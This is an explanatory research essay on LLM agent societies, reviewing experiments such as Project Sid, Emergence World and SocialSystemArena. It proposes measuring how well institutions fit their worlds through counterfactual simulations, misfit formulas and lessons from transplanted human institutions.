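# Testing AI agent societies in worlds where human institutions do not fit

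## When AI agents build elections, money or churches, what does it show?

An agent society is a group of AI programs that interact over many rounds in a shared simulated world, where they talk, trade and sometimes make rules for each other. Researchers now build these societies out of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agents often do familiar things, such as voting, paying taxes, passing credits around and preaching. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a religion appeared. Language models learn from a vast amount of writing about human societies, so an agent that holds an election may only be copying what it learned from that writing, rather than acting for the reasons people had. One way to test this is to put agents in a world where an election, a currency or a church is useless or harmful, and watch whether they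 give it up.

### Agents and the worlds they share

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program repeatedly gives it a description of its current situation and carries out the action the model picks. According to *The Energy Society* (2026), such an agent can interpret observations in ordinary language, keep a history of past events, communicate with other agents and choose new actions as conditions change.

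The model usually stays the same between calls, so whatever an agent learns has to be stored outside it, as text that the program puts into later prompts. An influential design came from Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town. The program saved each agent's experiences as sentences, fetched the relevant ones when needed, had the model draw broader reflections from them, and used both to plan. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which a fixed "persona" prompt sets the agent's initial disposition and a memory that the agent writes for itself grows during the run. Two agents running on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

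Agents share a world through tools, which are actions the program executes on request, such as walking somewhere or paying a neighbour. When one agent uses a tool, the program updates its record of the world, and the other agents see the new state in their next prompt. The world can be an online workspace instead of a town. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports outside observations of the AI Village, where 27 agents share a group chat, email and documents, and each has its own virtual computer.

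Simulated societies are decades old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the older agents followed hand-coded rules and lacked the background knowledge of the world that language models have. When language model agents cooperate, researchers have to ask whether the agents are drawing on what they have read about cooperation, a question that did not arise with the older agents.

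An institution is a set of rules, roles and expectations that governs what members of a group may, must or usually do, such as a tax or a court. A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that members uphold, with or without a written rule. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others do, like driving on the left. A human template is an institutional form that human societies have used and that training text describes. An agent that builds an institution might be copying such a template.

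### Project Sid

In 2024 the AI company Altera put groups of ten to more than a thousand agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported that the agents took up trades, changed their tax law by vote and spread a religion. How impressive this is depends on how much of it the designers built in.

In the tax experiment, 25 ordinary agents lived under a written constitution that required them to deposit 20% of their belongings in a community chest. Three more agents had instructions to campaign for or against taxation. An "election manager" collected opinions, drafted amendments, counted votes and rewrote the constitution halfway through a 20-minute run. The designers supplied the tax, the chest, the ballot and the election timetable, leaving the agents to give opinions, vote and comply. The agents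 paid about 20% at first. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, an amendment cut the rate to 5–10%, and average payments fell to 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed level, so the agents were responding to the law. The obvious source of the new rate is the sample instructions for an anti-tax campaigner, which include the opinion that the tax "should be around 5-10%".

The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody faith devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Of 500 agents, 20 started as priests with instructions to convert the others, and the number of converts kept rising over two and a half hours. But Ahn and colleagues counted converts by the words they used. An agent became a "direct convert" once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" and an "indirect convert" once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Even an agent that said it would not worship the Spaghetti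 Monster would have counted, and agents were never removed from the count. The experiment shows that talk about the religion spread, but not whether the religion changed how the agents lived.

The agents contributed most in the experiment on trades. Thirty agents with identical personalities and one shared goal, an efficient village, sorted themselves into farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths without anyone assigning the jobs. Their actions matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. When the researchers changed the goal to a military society, scouts and strategists appeared, and when the goal was an artistic society, curators and collectors did. This was a real division of labour, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the software module that let agents track each other's intentions. However, the roles are roughly the ones that any reader of stories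 about villages, armies and art colonies would list.

Ahn and colleagues conceded that their agents "cannot simulate de novo emergence" (emergence from nothing) of things like democracy or state-issued money, because the agents run on models that learned from existing human knowledge.

### Emergence World

Two years later, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) described a longer experiment with a richer setting. Five copies of one simulated town ran for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Roles, starting resources and rules were identical, and only the underlying model differed. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

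The designers again supplied the institutions. The town had a town hall, a library, a police station and dozens of other places. Its constitution had five articles, which agents could amend with 70% approval. Agents needed the town's currency, ComputeCredits, to recharge their energy, and they died if their energy ran out. They could also punch each other, steal, and burn down buildings, although their prompts and tool descriptions called these acts criminal.

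The towns turned out very differently. The crime counts below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's shorter account of the experiment, and the rest comes from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | Moderate, with real dissent |
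| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | The most votes, close to deadlock |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within about four days | 183 | 0 | A few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | 0 | None |

The GPT-5-mini agents had the same town hall as the Claude agents but never cast a vote in it, so a town hall evidently does not produce government by itself. The Claude town's 32 new articles are harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues write that on the first day its agents "spontaneously proposed and ratified twelve governance measures". One of these was an "inaction tax" on stagnant agents, which came from an agent named Flora. Flora's role description included instructions to push for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution" and said that the economy "should punish inaction". Another first-day law required research claims to be testable, but the constitution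 the agents started with already required evidence for any discovery to be recognised. A third agent had instructions to create rituals and traditions, so it would have been hard to give the agents much credit if the town had invented a festival.

Some influence from the designer is unavoidable. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that language model agents left to themselves tend to lose track of what they are doing, so designers add instructions, and each instruction narrows what can emerge independently of the designer's rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) similarly argues that market outcomes depend on the exchange rules the designer chose as well as on the agents.

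Some of the town's institutions, such as its police, also had form (what an institution looks like) without function (what it changes in the world). In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs. They found that agents in the original could file complaints at the police station, but these reports had no effect. Criminals gained nothing of value from crime, and the deaths appear to have come from lack of energy, not violence.

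Hyland-Wood and colleagues' own version, which used only a newer Grok model, gives another reason for caution. In one of their studies, a single agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes, and its role description calls for "physical confrontations". That study also rewarded crime, partly through a score called Influence. When they switched off the effects of Influence, crime fell in three of six matched pairs of runs and rose in the other three. Anchor, at least, seems to have followed its role description more closely than its incentives. Results also varied widely under identical rules, with between 0 and 33 crimes in three runs without any enforcement. This variation is a reason for care with the table above, which reports one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say that the broad pattern held when they repeated the runs, but they used the vendors' cheaper models and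 do not claim to rank them.

### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Prompts account for part of what agent societies do. If a designer removed every hint and the agents still built a government, there would be two ways to explain it.

One interpretation is that the agents worked out what their situation required. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) takes this view of a simulation inspired by Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people accept a ruler to escape a war of all against all. The agents began in anarchy, made agreements, handed enforcement to an authority and prospered. The survey says this demonstrates their potential to "spontaneously establish institutions through dialogue and experience".

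On the second interpretation, the agents were repeating Hobbes's argument, which is among the most discussed in political theory and will have appeared many times in any large language model's training data. A simulation that starts with Hobbes's problem and ends with his solution may have tested the model's recall of that argument.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that an observer could not tell whether agents were working out how to coordinate or repeating what their training data said about coordination. They were responding to an experiment in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose a word or letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. After many pairings the whole population settled on one choice, which the experimenters called a spontaneous convention. Barrie and Törnberg showed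 the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup reminded them of anything. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the experimenters answered that the models had mistaken the game for a two-player one. If each agent had kept the first letter that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the population would never have agreed. Small groups of committed dissenters could also overturn an established convention, which should not happen if agents simply follow memorized advice to keep a winning choice. Nor could such advice determine which of two equally good letters the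 population would adopt.

This is a good defence of conventions, but it does not extend to elections or money. They are not interchangeable with the alternatives, because training text is clearly weighted towards them. Flint Ashery and colleagues nearly concede this. They mention informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When asked, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

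Agents in a simulated village with fields, winters and thieves will set up a food store, a tax to fill it and a guard to watch it, whether they understand that these things help in their situation or are following a script from books about villages. An observation can favour one explanation over the other only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation, and in a human-like world the two mostly predict the same behaviour. Running the village for longer, or with a thousand agents, therefore does not help to tell the two explanations apart.

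Comparison with human subjects gives only a hint. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models matched people's first-round contributions to a shared fund, but the contributions did not decline over time as people's do. Letting members pay to punish others, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. This pattern fits the second explanation, because a script would be most useful for opening moves. But an agent could understand its situation and still react to punishment differently from a person.

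The two explanations may both be partly true. People also model new institutions on ones they have heard of, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to play coordination games the way theory predicts. Starting from a remembered election is a problem only if the agent cannot abandon elections when they stop working.

### A world where the usual answer is wrong

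Barrie and Törnberg argue that a model can recognise a familiar game's structure under new labels, so disguising the game will probably not help. They suggest inventing a completely novel game, but say researchers would then need a new model of human behaviour to compare the agents with, which would be worth studying in its own right. This is less of a problem if researchers judge the agents by how well they do in their world, not by how closely they resemble people.

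In Project Sid, villagers pay a 20% tax into a community chest. Suppose that goods stored together rot, so that any chest holding more than ten items is empty by morning, while the same goods keep in an agent's own bag. The tax would then destroy a fifth of what the villagers own every time they paid it. It would be maladaptive, meaning that it leaves the group worse off than having no such institution. Agents who respond to their situation should notice the empty chest and repeal the tax, or perhaps spread the goods over many small chests. Agents who follow the script should keep paying, and might even raise the rate to cover the shortfall or post a guard to catch a supposed thief.

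The experiment needs a control in which the same agents, with the same prompts, live in a village where the chest works normally. If the agents abolish the tax in both villages, they may just have a general bias against taxes. The agents must also be able to see the loss and have the power to act on it, because they can't remove a bad tax if the constitution is fixed, however well they understand the problem.

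*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) reversed parts of 15 norms from several cultures, so that a duty to respect seniors, for example, became a duty to respect children. This usefully makes training text a poor guide to the local rules. But a village that honours its children may do just as well as one that honours its elders. The test proposed here needs a world where keeping the old habit harms the group, and unfamiliar rules alone don't ensure that.

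Designers can make human institutions fit a world poorly by changing its physics, economics or incentives. Physics covers what can happen and how fast. If messages take a week to cross the map, a national vote may settle a question that has already changed. Economics covers what is scarce and what it takes to make. If any agent can copy any good for free, there is nothing for a currency to ration. Incentives are what agents gain or lose by their actions. If filing a crime report earned an agent energy whether or not the report was true, a police station would fill up with false accusations, and the town might be better off closing it.

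## When does an institution fit a world, and how can misfit be measured?

Fit is how well an institution serves a stated goal in a given world, compared with the feasible alternatives. Villagers who keep filling a chest that rots its contents plainly have a bad rule, but most cases will be less clear. A tax might waste a little and still pay for something useful, and a slow vote might still be better than no vote. An experiment therefore needs a number for fit. Researchers who study fisheries, forests and irrigation have argued about fit since the 1990s, so their work is a good place to start.

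### Fit in forests, fisheries and rivers

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use and that overuse destroys, such as a fishery. Until the 1980s many scholars presumed that users could not organise themselves to protect such a resource, and recommended government control or private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed common-pool resources for a long time. These communities shared no specific rules, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight more general "design principles". The second is "congruence between appropriation and provision rules and local conditions". Appropriation rules govern who may take what, and provision rules govern who must contribute labour, materials or money.

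Some irrigation systems in Peru illustrate congruence. In normal years, farmers receive water in proportion to what their fields need. When water runs short, they change the rule so that every household first gets a subsistence minimum. Either rule alone would serve them badly in some years.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked Ostrom's principles against 91 studies, from which they drew 77 separate cases. Thirty cases had usable information both on success and on whether the rules for taking the resource matched local conditions. All 20 successful communities had matching rules, as did five of the ten that failed. In these cases, matching rules look close to necessary for success but are clearly not sufficient.

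The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Cox and colleagues relied on the original authors' descriptions, and an author who knew that a forest was ruined may have been more likely to judge its rules unsuitable. Also, no one could observe how the same community would have done under a different rule.

The local conditions an institution must fit include the people who live under it. The municipality of Dhulikhel, in Nepal, banned taking anything from a forest where villagers had traditionally gathered leaf litter for their animals and fallen twigs for firewood. Few complied, and the forest came under heavy pressure. A total ban would protect trees best if people obeyed it, but this one did not suit the villagers.

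The phrase "problem of fit" comes from a 1997 discussion paper, which Folke, Pritchard and colleagues (2007) republished with new reflections in *The Problem of Fit between Ecosystems and Institutions*. They treat people and ecosystems as one system that works on many scales of time and space, so an institution can be wrong for its world by being too slow or by covering the wrong area. For example, the SARAS Institute's *Scale mismatches in social-ecological systems* points out that oaks and elephants breed slowly and need consistent policies over long periods, which are hard to maintain through electoral terms of five or six years.

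Young (2002), in *Matching institutions and ecosystems*, describes several ways misfits arise. A right to a fixed quantity of water for each user of a river works until a dry year, when the claims add up to more than the river holds. The remedy is to give each user a percentage of the year's flow. In other cases, a rule stops working because the world changes, as when long-range trawlers overwhelmed the arrangements governing North Atlantic fisheries. Misfits can also serve particular groups' interests. Leaders in the western territories of the nineteenth-century United States wanted enough settlers to qualify for statehood, so they defended unsuitable land tenure systems with the doctrine that "rain follows the plow".

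Young also observes that misfits often survive after everybody knows about them. This complicates the test proposed here, because an agent society that keeps a bad rule may be doing so for the same reasons human societies do, rather than repeating its training text. A designer can remove one of those reasons by building the world so that nobody profits from the bad rule.

Measurement is the weak point of this literature. *Public Participation and Institutional Fit* says the concept is ambiguous about what good fit is and how to diagnose it, and *Conservation success as a function of good alignment* (2014) says there have been few rigorous tests. Ekstrom and Crona (2017), in *Institutional misfit and environmental change*, quantified fit by looking for gaps in how United States federal law covers ocean acidification. They found that fit improved between 2006 and 2013, although many gaps remained.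 But a law can mention a problem without doing anything about it. Cox (2012), in *Diagnosing Institutional Fit*, comes closer to what an experiment needs by treating a claim of fit as a formal proposition that links a set of variables to an outcome.

### A formula for misfit

A simulation allows something that no field study of a forest can offer: researchers can run the same society again under a different rule. Let V(I, W) stand for how well a group of agents does, by a stated goal and averaged over many runs, when it lives under institution I in world W. Then:

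Misfit of I in W = V(best feasible institution, W) − V(I, W)

The goal and the agents must be the same in both terms. If the misfit is zero, no feasible alternative does better. If it is above zero, the institution is suboptimal, though many suboptimal institutions are still worth having. An institution is maladaptive only if V(I, W) is lower than what the same agents achieve in the same world with no institution.

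For example, in an invented fishery, five agents share a stock of 100 units of fish. Each agent that enters the water destroys 10 units, perhaps by trampling the spawning ground. The stock left after the harvest doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of 100. The goal is to maximize the group's total catch over 12 rounds, minus one unit a round for monitoring if the group has a rule to enforce.

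The agents have to leave 50 units in the water each round for the stock to return to 100. If k agents enter, they destroy 10k units, so the sustainable catch per round is 100 − 10k − 50, or 50 − 10k. In the twelfth and final round, the agents can take everything that remains, 100 − 10k. Eleven sustainable catches plus the final one, minus 12 for monitoring, total 638 − 120k.

| Arrangement | Steady catch per round | Net catch over 12 rounds | Misfit |
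|---|---|---|---|
| One agent harvests for all | 40 | 518 | 0 |
| Two agents harvest for all | 30 | 398 | 120 |
| Equal quotas, all five enter | 0 | 38 | 480 |
| No rule | None after the first round | 50 | 468 |

With no rule, all five agents enter at once, destroy 50 units and take the other 50, leaving nothing to regrow. Equal quotas do slightly worse. The five agents enter every round, destroy 50 units and have to leave the remaining 50 alone, so they catch nothing for eleven rounds. In the twelfth they take the 50 units they could have taken in the first, but by then they have lost 12 to monitoring. Equal quotas are therefore maladaptive in this world. Sending two harvesters is merely suboptimal, since the group gets 120 units less than with one harvester but still almost eight times as much as with no rule.

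The matching control world differs only in the damage each entrant does, which is zero. Five agents with equal quotas can then take 50 units in every round before the last and 100 in the last, which nets 638, and no other arrangement beats that. Many people would suggest equal quotas for a shared fishery, and in an ordinary fishery they would be right.

No agent gains from equal quotas in the damaged fishery either. An even split of 38 units gives each agent 7.6, compared with 10 when there is no rule, so agents who keep the quotas can't be protecting a privilege.

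### Which alternatives count as feasible

The formula depends on what counts as "feasible". A single harvester would bring in 530 units if nobody had to watch the others. If these agents poach whenever nobody is watching, they cannot reach 530, and the fair comparison is 518.

Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that the familiar economic institutions all come from one case, human societies, and that artificial agents with other abilities might need different ones. To search for these, they describe an institution separately from the agents who run it, as a record of its positions, rights, procedures and so on. An institution is coherent if this record does not contradict itself. It is implementable if agents with given abilities could carry it out in a given environment. It is viable if the resulting behaviour does well by a declared criterion. Viability depends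 on what the agents want and believe, and partly on chance.

In the fishery, a law that gives two agents each the sole right to enter is incoherent. A law that gives entry to whoever has caught the least so far is coherent, but agents who keep no record of past catches cannot implement it. A law that appoints one harvester is coherent and can be implemented, but it fails if the other four agents ignore it.

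This gives a workable meaning to "feasible". The candidates are the coherent institutions that these agents could implement in this world, and V measures how viable each one is. The candidates will change with the agents' abilities. For example, Gurney and Morstatter cite an economic result that sufficiently complete memory can do the job of money, so agents with a perfect shared record may have no use for a currency that forgetful agents need.

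To estimate V, researchers would impose each candidate institution on fresh copies of the agents and run the world many times. They would then run the world without imposing an institution, let the agents choose one, and look up the misfit of their choice. If the agents do badly even under the best imposed rule, the problem is carrying out rules, not choosing them.

### Whether the agents drop the template

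Misfit describes how costly an institution is. To find out whether agents respond to that cost, researchers also need to know how often they adopt the institution when it helps and when it harms. A simple measure of persistence is a difference between two shares:

Persistence gap = share of runs that adopt the template in the human-like world − share that adopt it in the counterfactual world

A counterfactual world is one whose rules differ from those under which human institutions developed. Suppose 18 of 20 groups adopt a human template, equal quotas, in the ordinary fishery. If 17 of 20 also adopt it in a counterfactual fishery where entering does damage, the gap between the two adoption rates is 0.90 − 0.85, or 0.05, and groups use the template almost as often in both worlds. If only 3 of 20 do, the gap is 0.75, and most groups have responded to the difference between the worlds. A negative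 gap would mean that agents adopt the template more often where it hurts them.

Any report of the results should give the two shares alongside the gap, because a template that no group adopts in either world also has a gap of zero, which is not a sign of stubbornness. The number of runs also matters. A gap of 0.05 in this example is a difference of one group, and the crime counts reported by Hyland-Wood and colleagues show how much runs under identical rules can differ.

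When adoption is measured also matters. Agents who begin with equal quotas, catch nothing for two rounds and then switch to a single harvester have behaved sensibly. Their first rule reflects their prior, as a model's choices tend to before it has evidence from its present environment. Measuring adoption only after the first round would group them with agents who never learn. It is better to record adoption at the start and at the end, along with the number of rounds a group took to drop the rule.

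A large gap and a high misfit would still be a poor result, because the agents would have noticed that the template was failing but replaced it with something equally bad. In the damaged fishery, for example, abandoning quotas for a free-for-all gains the group only 12 units out of a possible 480.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

All of this assumes that researchers can tell which institution a group has. Agents may vote to appoint one harvester and then all go fishing anyway. Scoring the text of their law would give them a misfit of zero, although they follow no rule in practice and pay for a useless monitor.

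Human communities can also have formal rules that they don't strictly apply. Cox and colleagues cite a study of three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three formally had penalties that rose with the offence, but only the community that managed its forest successfully applied them strictly.

Researchers can test whether an institution has a function as well as a form by searching the simulation's logs for its effects. They can check whether an agent's balance falls after a court fines it, and whether an agent without a permit can still enter the water. They can also repeal the rule in half of the runs and compare how agents behave afterwards. The tax in Project Sid would pass the last test, since payments followed the law, while the police reports in Emergence World would fail all three.

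Gurney and Morstatter use a similar criterion for money-like accounts. A ledger counts as binding only if its entries limit what agents can do and a change in an account creates, settles or moves a claim. Otherwise it is a game score. For example, if an agent's balance drops to zero and it can still buy everything it could buy before, the town has no currency, even if the agents say it does.

Measuring a society's total output can't replace these checks. Gurney and Morstatter simulated copied agents under three institutions that differed in who owned the copies and who got paid. The agents completed the same tasks in exactly the same way under all three.

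### Seven governments as office workflows

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) have already imposed different institutions on the same agents and compared the results. They turned seven historical governments into workflows for language model agents, in a framework called SocialSystemArena. Qin and Han China, the Soviet party-state and the Mongol Empire became chains, in which each agent does its part and passes the work on. Tang China and the United States federal government became chains with reviewers who can reject work. Edo Japan became a coordinator with four agents working in parallel, and Athens became a proposer with seven voters. A single agent provided the baseline.

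Three models ran each workflow on two sets of tasks. PinchBench has 23 short tasks, such as managing a calendar, drafting emails and handling files. ClaweBench has 104 longer, multi-step tasks. Each cell in the table gives the average PinchBench score, then the average ClaweBench score, in per cent.

| Government | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 / 45.0 | 21.7 / 47.3 | 63.8 / 20.0 |
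| Qin-Han China | 79.5 / 49.8 | 30.2 / 55.0 | 65.3 / 25.4 |
| Soviet party-state | 61.6 / 47.1 | 8.7 / 55.5 | 63.4 / 23.6 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 / 46.7 | 67.3 / 51.4 | 46.3 / 23.6 |
| Tang China | 88.2 / 44.9 | 21.6 / 49.5 | 27.2 / 21.9 |
| United States | 43.0 / 37.9 | 13.0 / 51.5 | 51.1 / 15.7 |
| Edo Japan | 83.7 / 42.6 | 12.3 / 47.8 | 87.7 / 16.7 |
| Athens | 68.4 / 42.5 | 12.9 / 49.8 | 57.9 / 15.9 |

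On PinchBench, five of the seven governments scored below the single agent with Kimi and five did with Gemini, but all seven beat it with MiniMax. One of the five shortfalls with Kimi is tiny (0.1 points for Tang), as is one with Gemini (0.4 for the Soviet workflow), and each score comes from one evaluation run, so four clear failures out of seven is the safer count for each model. The pattern was different on ClaweBench, where four governments scored below the single agent with MiniMax, three with Gemini and none with Kimi, and the differences between governments were much smaller.

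The Tang workflow best illustrates why misfit has to be measured with the same agents. Its rules were the same for all three models, but its misfit on PinchBench is zero with MiniMax, where no other workflow scored higher, and 60.5 points with Gemini (87.7 − 27.2). With Kimi it is 45.7 points. Fei and colleagues traced the problem with Kimi to the review office, which can send a plan back to the planners for revision. The reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached their 32-step limit without an approved plan.

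Calling these governments maladaptive would stretch the term a little, because they are compared with a single agent rather than a group without institutions. A single agent is a different arrangement that needs far fewer resources. The fair comparison would be several agents with the same tools and no assigned roles. Fei and colleagues say that they varied only the government, but each government has its own number of agents and its own role prompts, so the results don't show how much of the difference is due to the structure.

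Fit to a task is also weaker evidence than fit to a world. The agents did not choose their government and could not repeal it. The Tang agents on Kimi could not abolish the review office however many plans it rejected, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have. The tasks were also ordinary office work, with no resource to deplete and no winners and losers who had to live with the outcome. A bad decision about a calendar does not make the next task harder, whereas overfishing in one round leaves fewer fish for the next. Most importantly, the governments that failed did so because of what the models could and couldn't do, not because the tasks made a good human arrangement harmful. The experiment does establish that researchers can't infer an institution's value from history or theory and have to measure it with the agents they intend to study.

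### Goals, horizons and alternatives

The quality of a misfit score depends on the choices that go into it, and the choice of goal is the most contentious. Farrell and Thiel (2013), in *Nudging Evolution?*, insist that any analysis of fit must specify "to what end" and "for whom". They also note that the concept of fit, as Young introduced it, assumes that the people involved broadly share the same values, which they may not.

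In the fishery, having one agent do all the harvesting nets 518 units whether or not that agent shares them, which makes it the best rule for total catch. But if the harvester keeps everything, the other four agents get nothing, so the rule scores 0 on the catch of the worst-off agent, behind equal quotas (7.6) and a free-for-all (10). Sharing the catch equally would give each agent 103.6 units and satisfy both goals, but a researcher who looked only at the total could not tell whether the agents had shared it.

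Which government fits better also depends on the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. With MiniMax, the Tang workflow scored 88.2% on PinchBench and used about 92,000 tokens per task, while the Edo workflow scored 83.7% and used about 48,000.

Researchers should fix the goal before they see any results, since otherwise they could find one by which almost any institution scores badly. They should probably also tell the agents what the goal is. If the agents care about equal treatment and the researcher measures success by the number of fish, high misfit may only mean that the agents and the researcher disagree about what the fishery is for.

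Whether an institution appears to fit can depend on how many rounds are counted. In the ordinary fishery, agents who keep equal quotas net 49 units a round before the final harvest, while agents with no rule take all 100 at once. The quotas have brought in 98 units after two rounds and 147 after three. A researcher who stopped after two rounds and ignored the fish still in the water would find the quotas worse than no rule and call a good institution maladaptive. The result also depends on whether the agents know which round is the last. In the damaged fishery, equal quotas net 38 units only because of the last round's catch. Agents who did not know which round was the last would never take that catch and would finish at −12.

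The world itself may change over long enough periods. *How fit turns into misfit and back* (2013) compares shared pastures in four African floodplains and finds fit in precolonial times, misfit later, and one case of fit in the postcolonial period. An average over the whole history would hide these changes, so researchers should calculate misfit separately for each phase of a world that changes partway through.

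The list of alternatives is the easiest of the three choices to get wrong, because nobody can try every possible rule. Suppose the agents in the damaged fishery keep their equal quotas but close the water every other round. In each open round, the five agents destroy 50 units, take 25 and leave 25. The remaining 25 double twice, returning to 100 by the next opening. Over 12 rounds this nets 163, which is far below 518 but more than three times what a free-for-all brings in. *Introducing Ecological Dynamics into Common-Pool Resource Experiments* (2010) notes that long-lasting human systems tend to regulate where, when and how people harvest instead of how much, so a closed season is not an unusual rule.

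The claim that equal quotas are maladaptive in this world is therefore true of one version of equal quotas and false of another. Gurney and Morstatter make the general point that an institution's name refers to a family of arrangements. Researchers have to state exactly which version they count as the template and which changes turn it into a different institution. The agents may also come up with a rule that isn't on the researchers' list. If it does better than the supposed best rule, the misfit score is negative, and the researchers have to add the new rule to the list and recalculate every other score.

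## What does the history of transplanted human institutions teach?

Governments have often copied institutions from other countries and found that the copies didn't work as the originals did. An agent that drafts a constitution is likewise using a form that people developed under other conditions. The human cases can't settle what agents are doing, but they suggest reasons a society might keep an institution that doesn't work and ways researchers might tell those reasons apart.

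### Looking like a state

After violent conflict in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission provided a modern courthouse and jail at a cost of millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates rarely visited, and staff got paid when funds were available. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use this case to illustrate isomorphic mimicry, the adoption of the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere without its function.

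Their account of public finance in Mozambique shows that the split between form and function need not be total. In the two decades after its war, Mozambique rewrote its budget laws and installed a new information system that moves money more efficiently. It outscored every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius on an assessment that aid donors designed. But it averaged a B for its laws and procedures and a C for what officials did with them. The budget documents were exemplary, yet it was hard to find out how the government spent the money. Internal audit was poor, and powerful state-owned companies reported little or nothing. Ministry officials complained that the new system required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

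Copying the outward form of successful countries' institutions can be the best strategy for everyone involved except the people who need those institutions to work, such as those waiting for a trial. Pritchett and colleagues start from the fact that a public organisation has to persuade others that it deserves its budget and powers. It can do so by getting results, or by pointing out that it does things the way successful countries do. Results in schools and courts come slowly and are hard to see from outside, whereas a new law is visible at once. Donors also have to report progress every year, and it is convenient for them to count training sessions held and reforms passed. A manager who copies "best practice" is safe even if it fails, while one who tries something unfamiliar takes a risk for little reward.

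Copying also tends to overload the organisation that does it. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing: a new organisation gets tasks that are too complex, too soon, and breaks down. Suppose a young customs service adopts a foreign tariff code with high rates and dozens of exemptions. The high rates give importers good reason to offer bribes, and the exemptions make it hard to catch an officer who puts a shipment in the wrong category. The service might have coped with a single low rate, but under the complicated code its officers may end up collecting money mainly for themselves, which would give them good reason to oppose reform.

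Failures like these can last for decades because the usual responses are reasonable but don't make the task easier for the organisation that has to carry it out. A government can adopt a better policy, train its staff, spend more, or set up a separate project that works around the broken ministry. In India, a 1996 survey of rural schools in several states found 48% of teachers absent. The government responded with a national programme of new buildings, extra teachers and more training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%.

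### How far state capability has stalled

The best evidence that institutions with the same form can function very differently comes from a test of postal services. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers sent ten misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. All of these countries had signed a convention that requires them to return such letters within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days. Twenty-five countries, including Egypt and Ghana, returned none in that time, even though the same rule applied to them.

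Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long weak states would take to become capable. They took ratings of government performance from 2008, scaled them so that Somalia scored 1 and Singapore 10, and assumed every country was at Somalia's level at independence. Myanmar scored 2.5 sixty years after independence, so it had gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. At that pace, it would need another 300 years to gain the remaining 7.5. On average across three such ratings, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years.

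These figures are best read as illustrations. Haiti scored slightly higher than Côte d'Ivoire for government effectiveness, but the method estimates that Haiti would need 640 years to reach Singapore's level and Côte d'Ivoire only 168. This is because Haiti became independent in 1804 and Côte d'Ivoire in 1960, so the same small gain counts as much slower progress for Haiti.

Measurements over time are more informative. Pritchett (2020), in *An update in 2020 of the Big Stuck in State Capability*, found that capability fell between 1996 and 2018 in 62 of 111 developing countries. Only nine improved by more than half a point a decade on a ten-point scale. The World Bank rescales the indicators behind this count every year around the world average, so they would not show an improvement that all countries shared. But a second index without this problem declined in an even larger share of countries,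 70 of 90. A third index showed much more improvement than the other two, and Pritchett could not explain why.

Mimicry may not be the cause of stalled capability, since war or poverty could also hold back a government that had never copied anything. A more specific sign of mimicry is that countries with different needs adopt the same reforms. In *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013), Krause, a public finance researcher, cites a survey of budget reform in 31 African countries. Most were pursuing the same few techniques, often all at once, although rich countries differ widely in whether and how they use them. Separate analyses of local needs in 31 countries would be very unlikely to lead to such similar reforms.

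### When copying works

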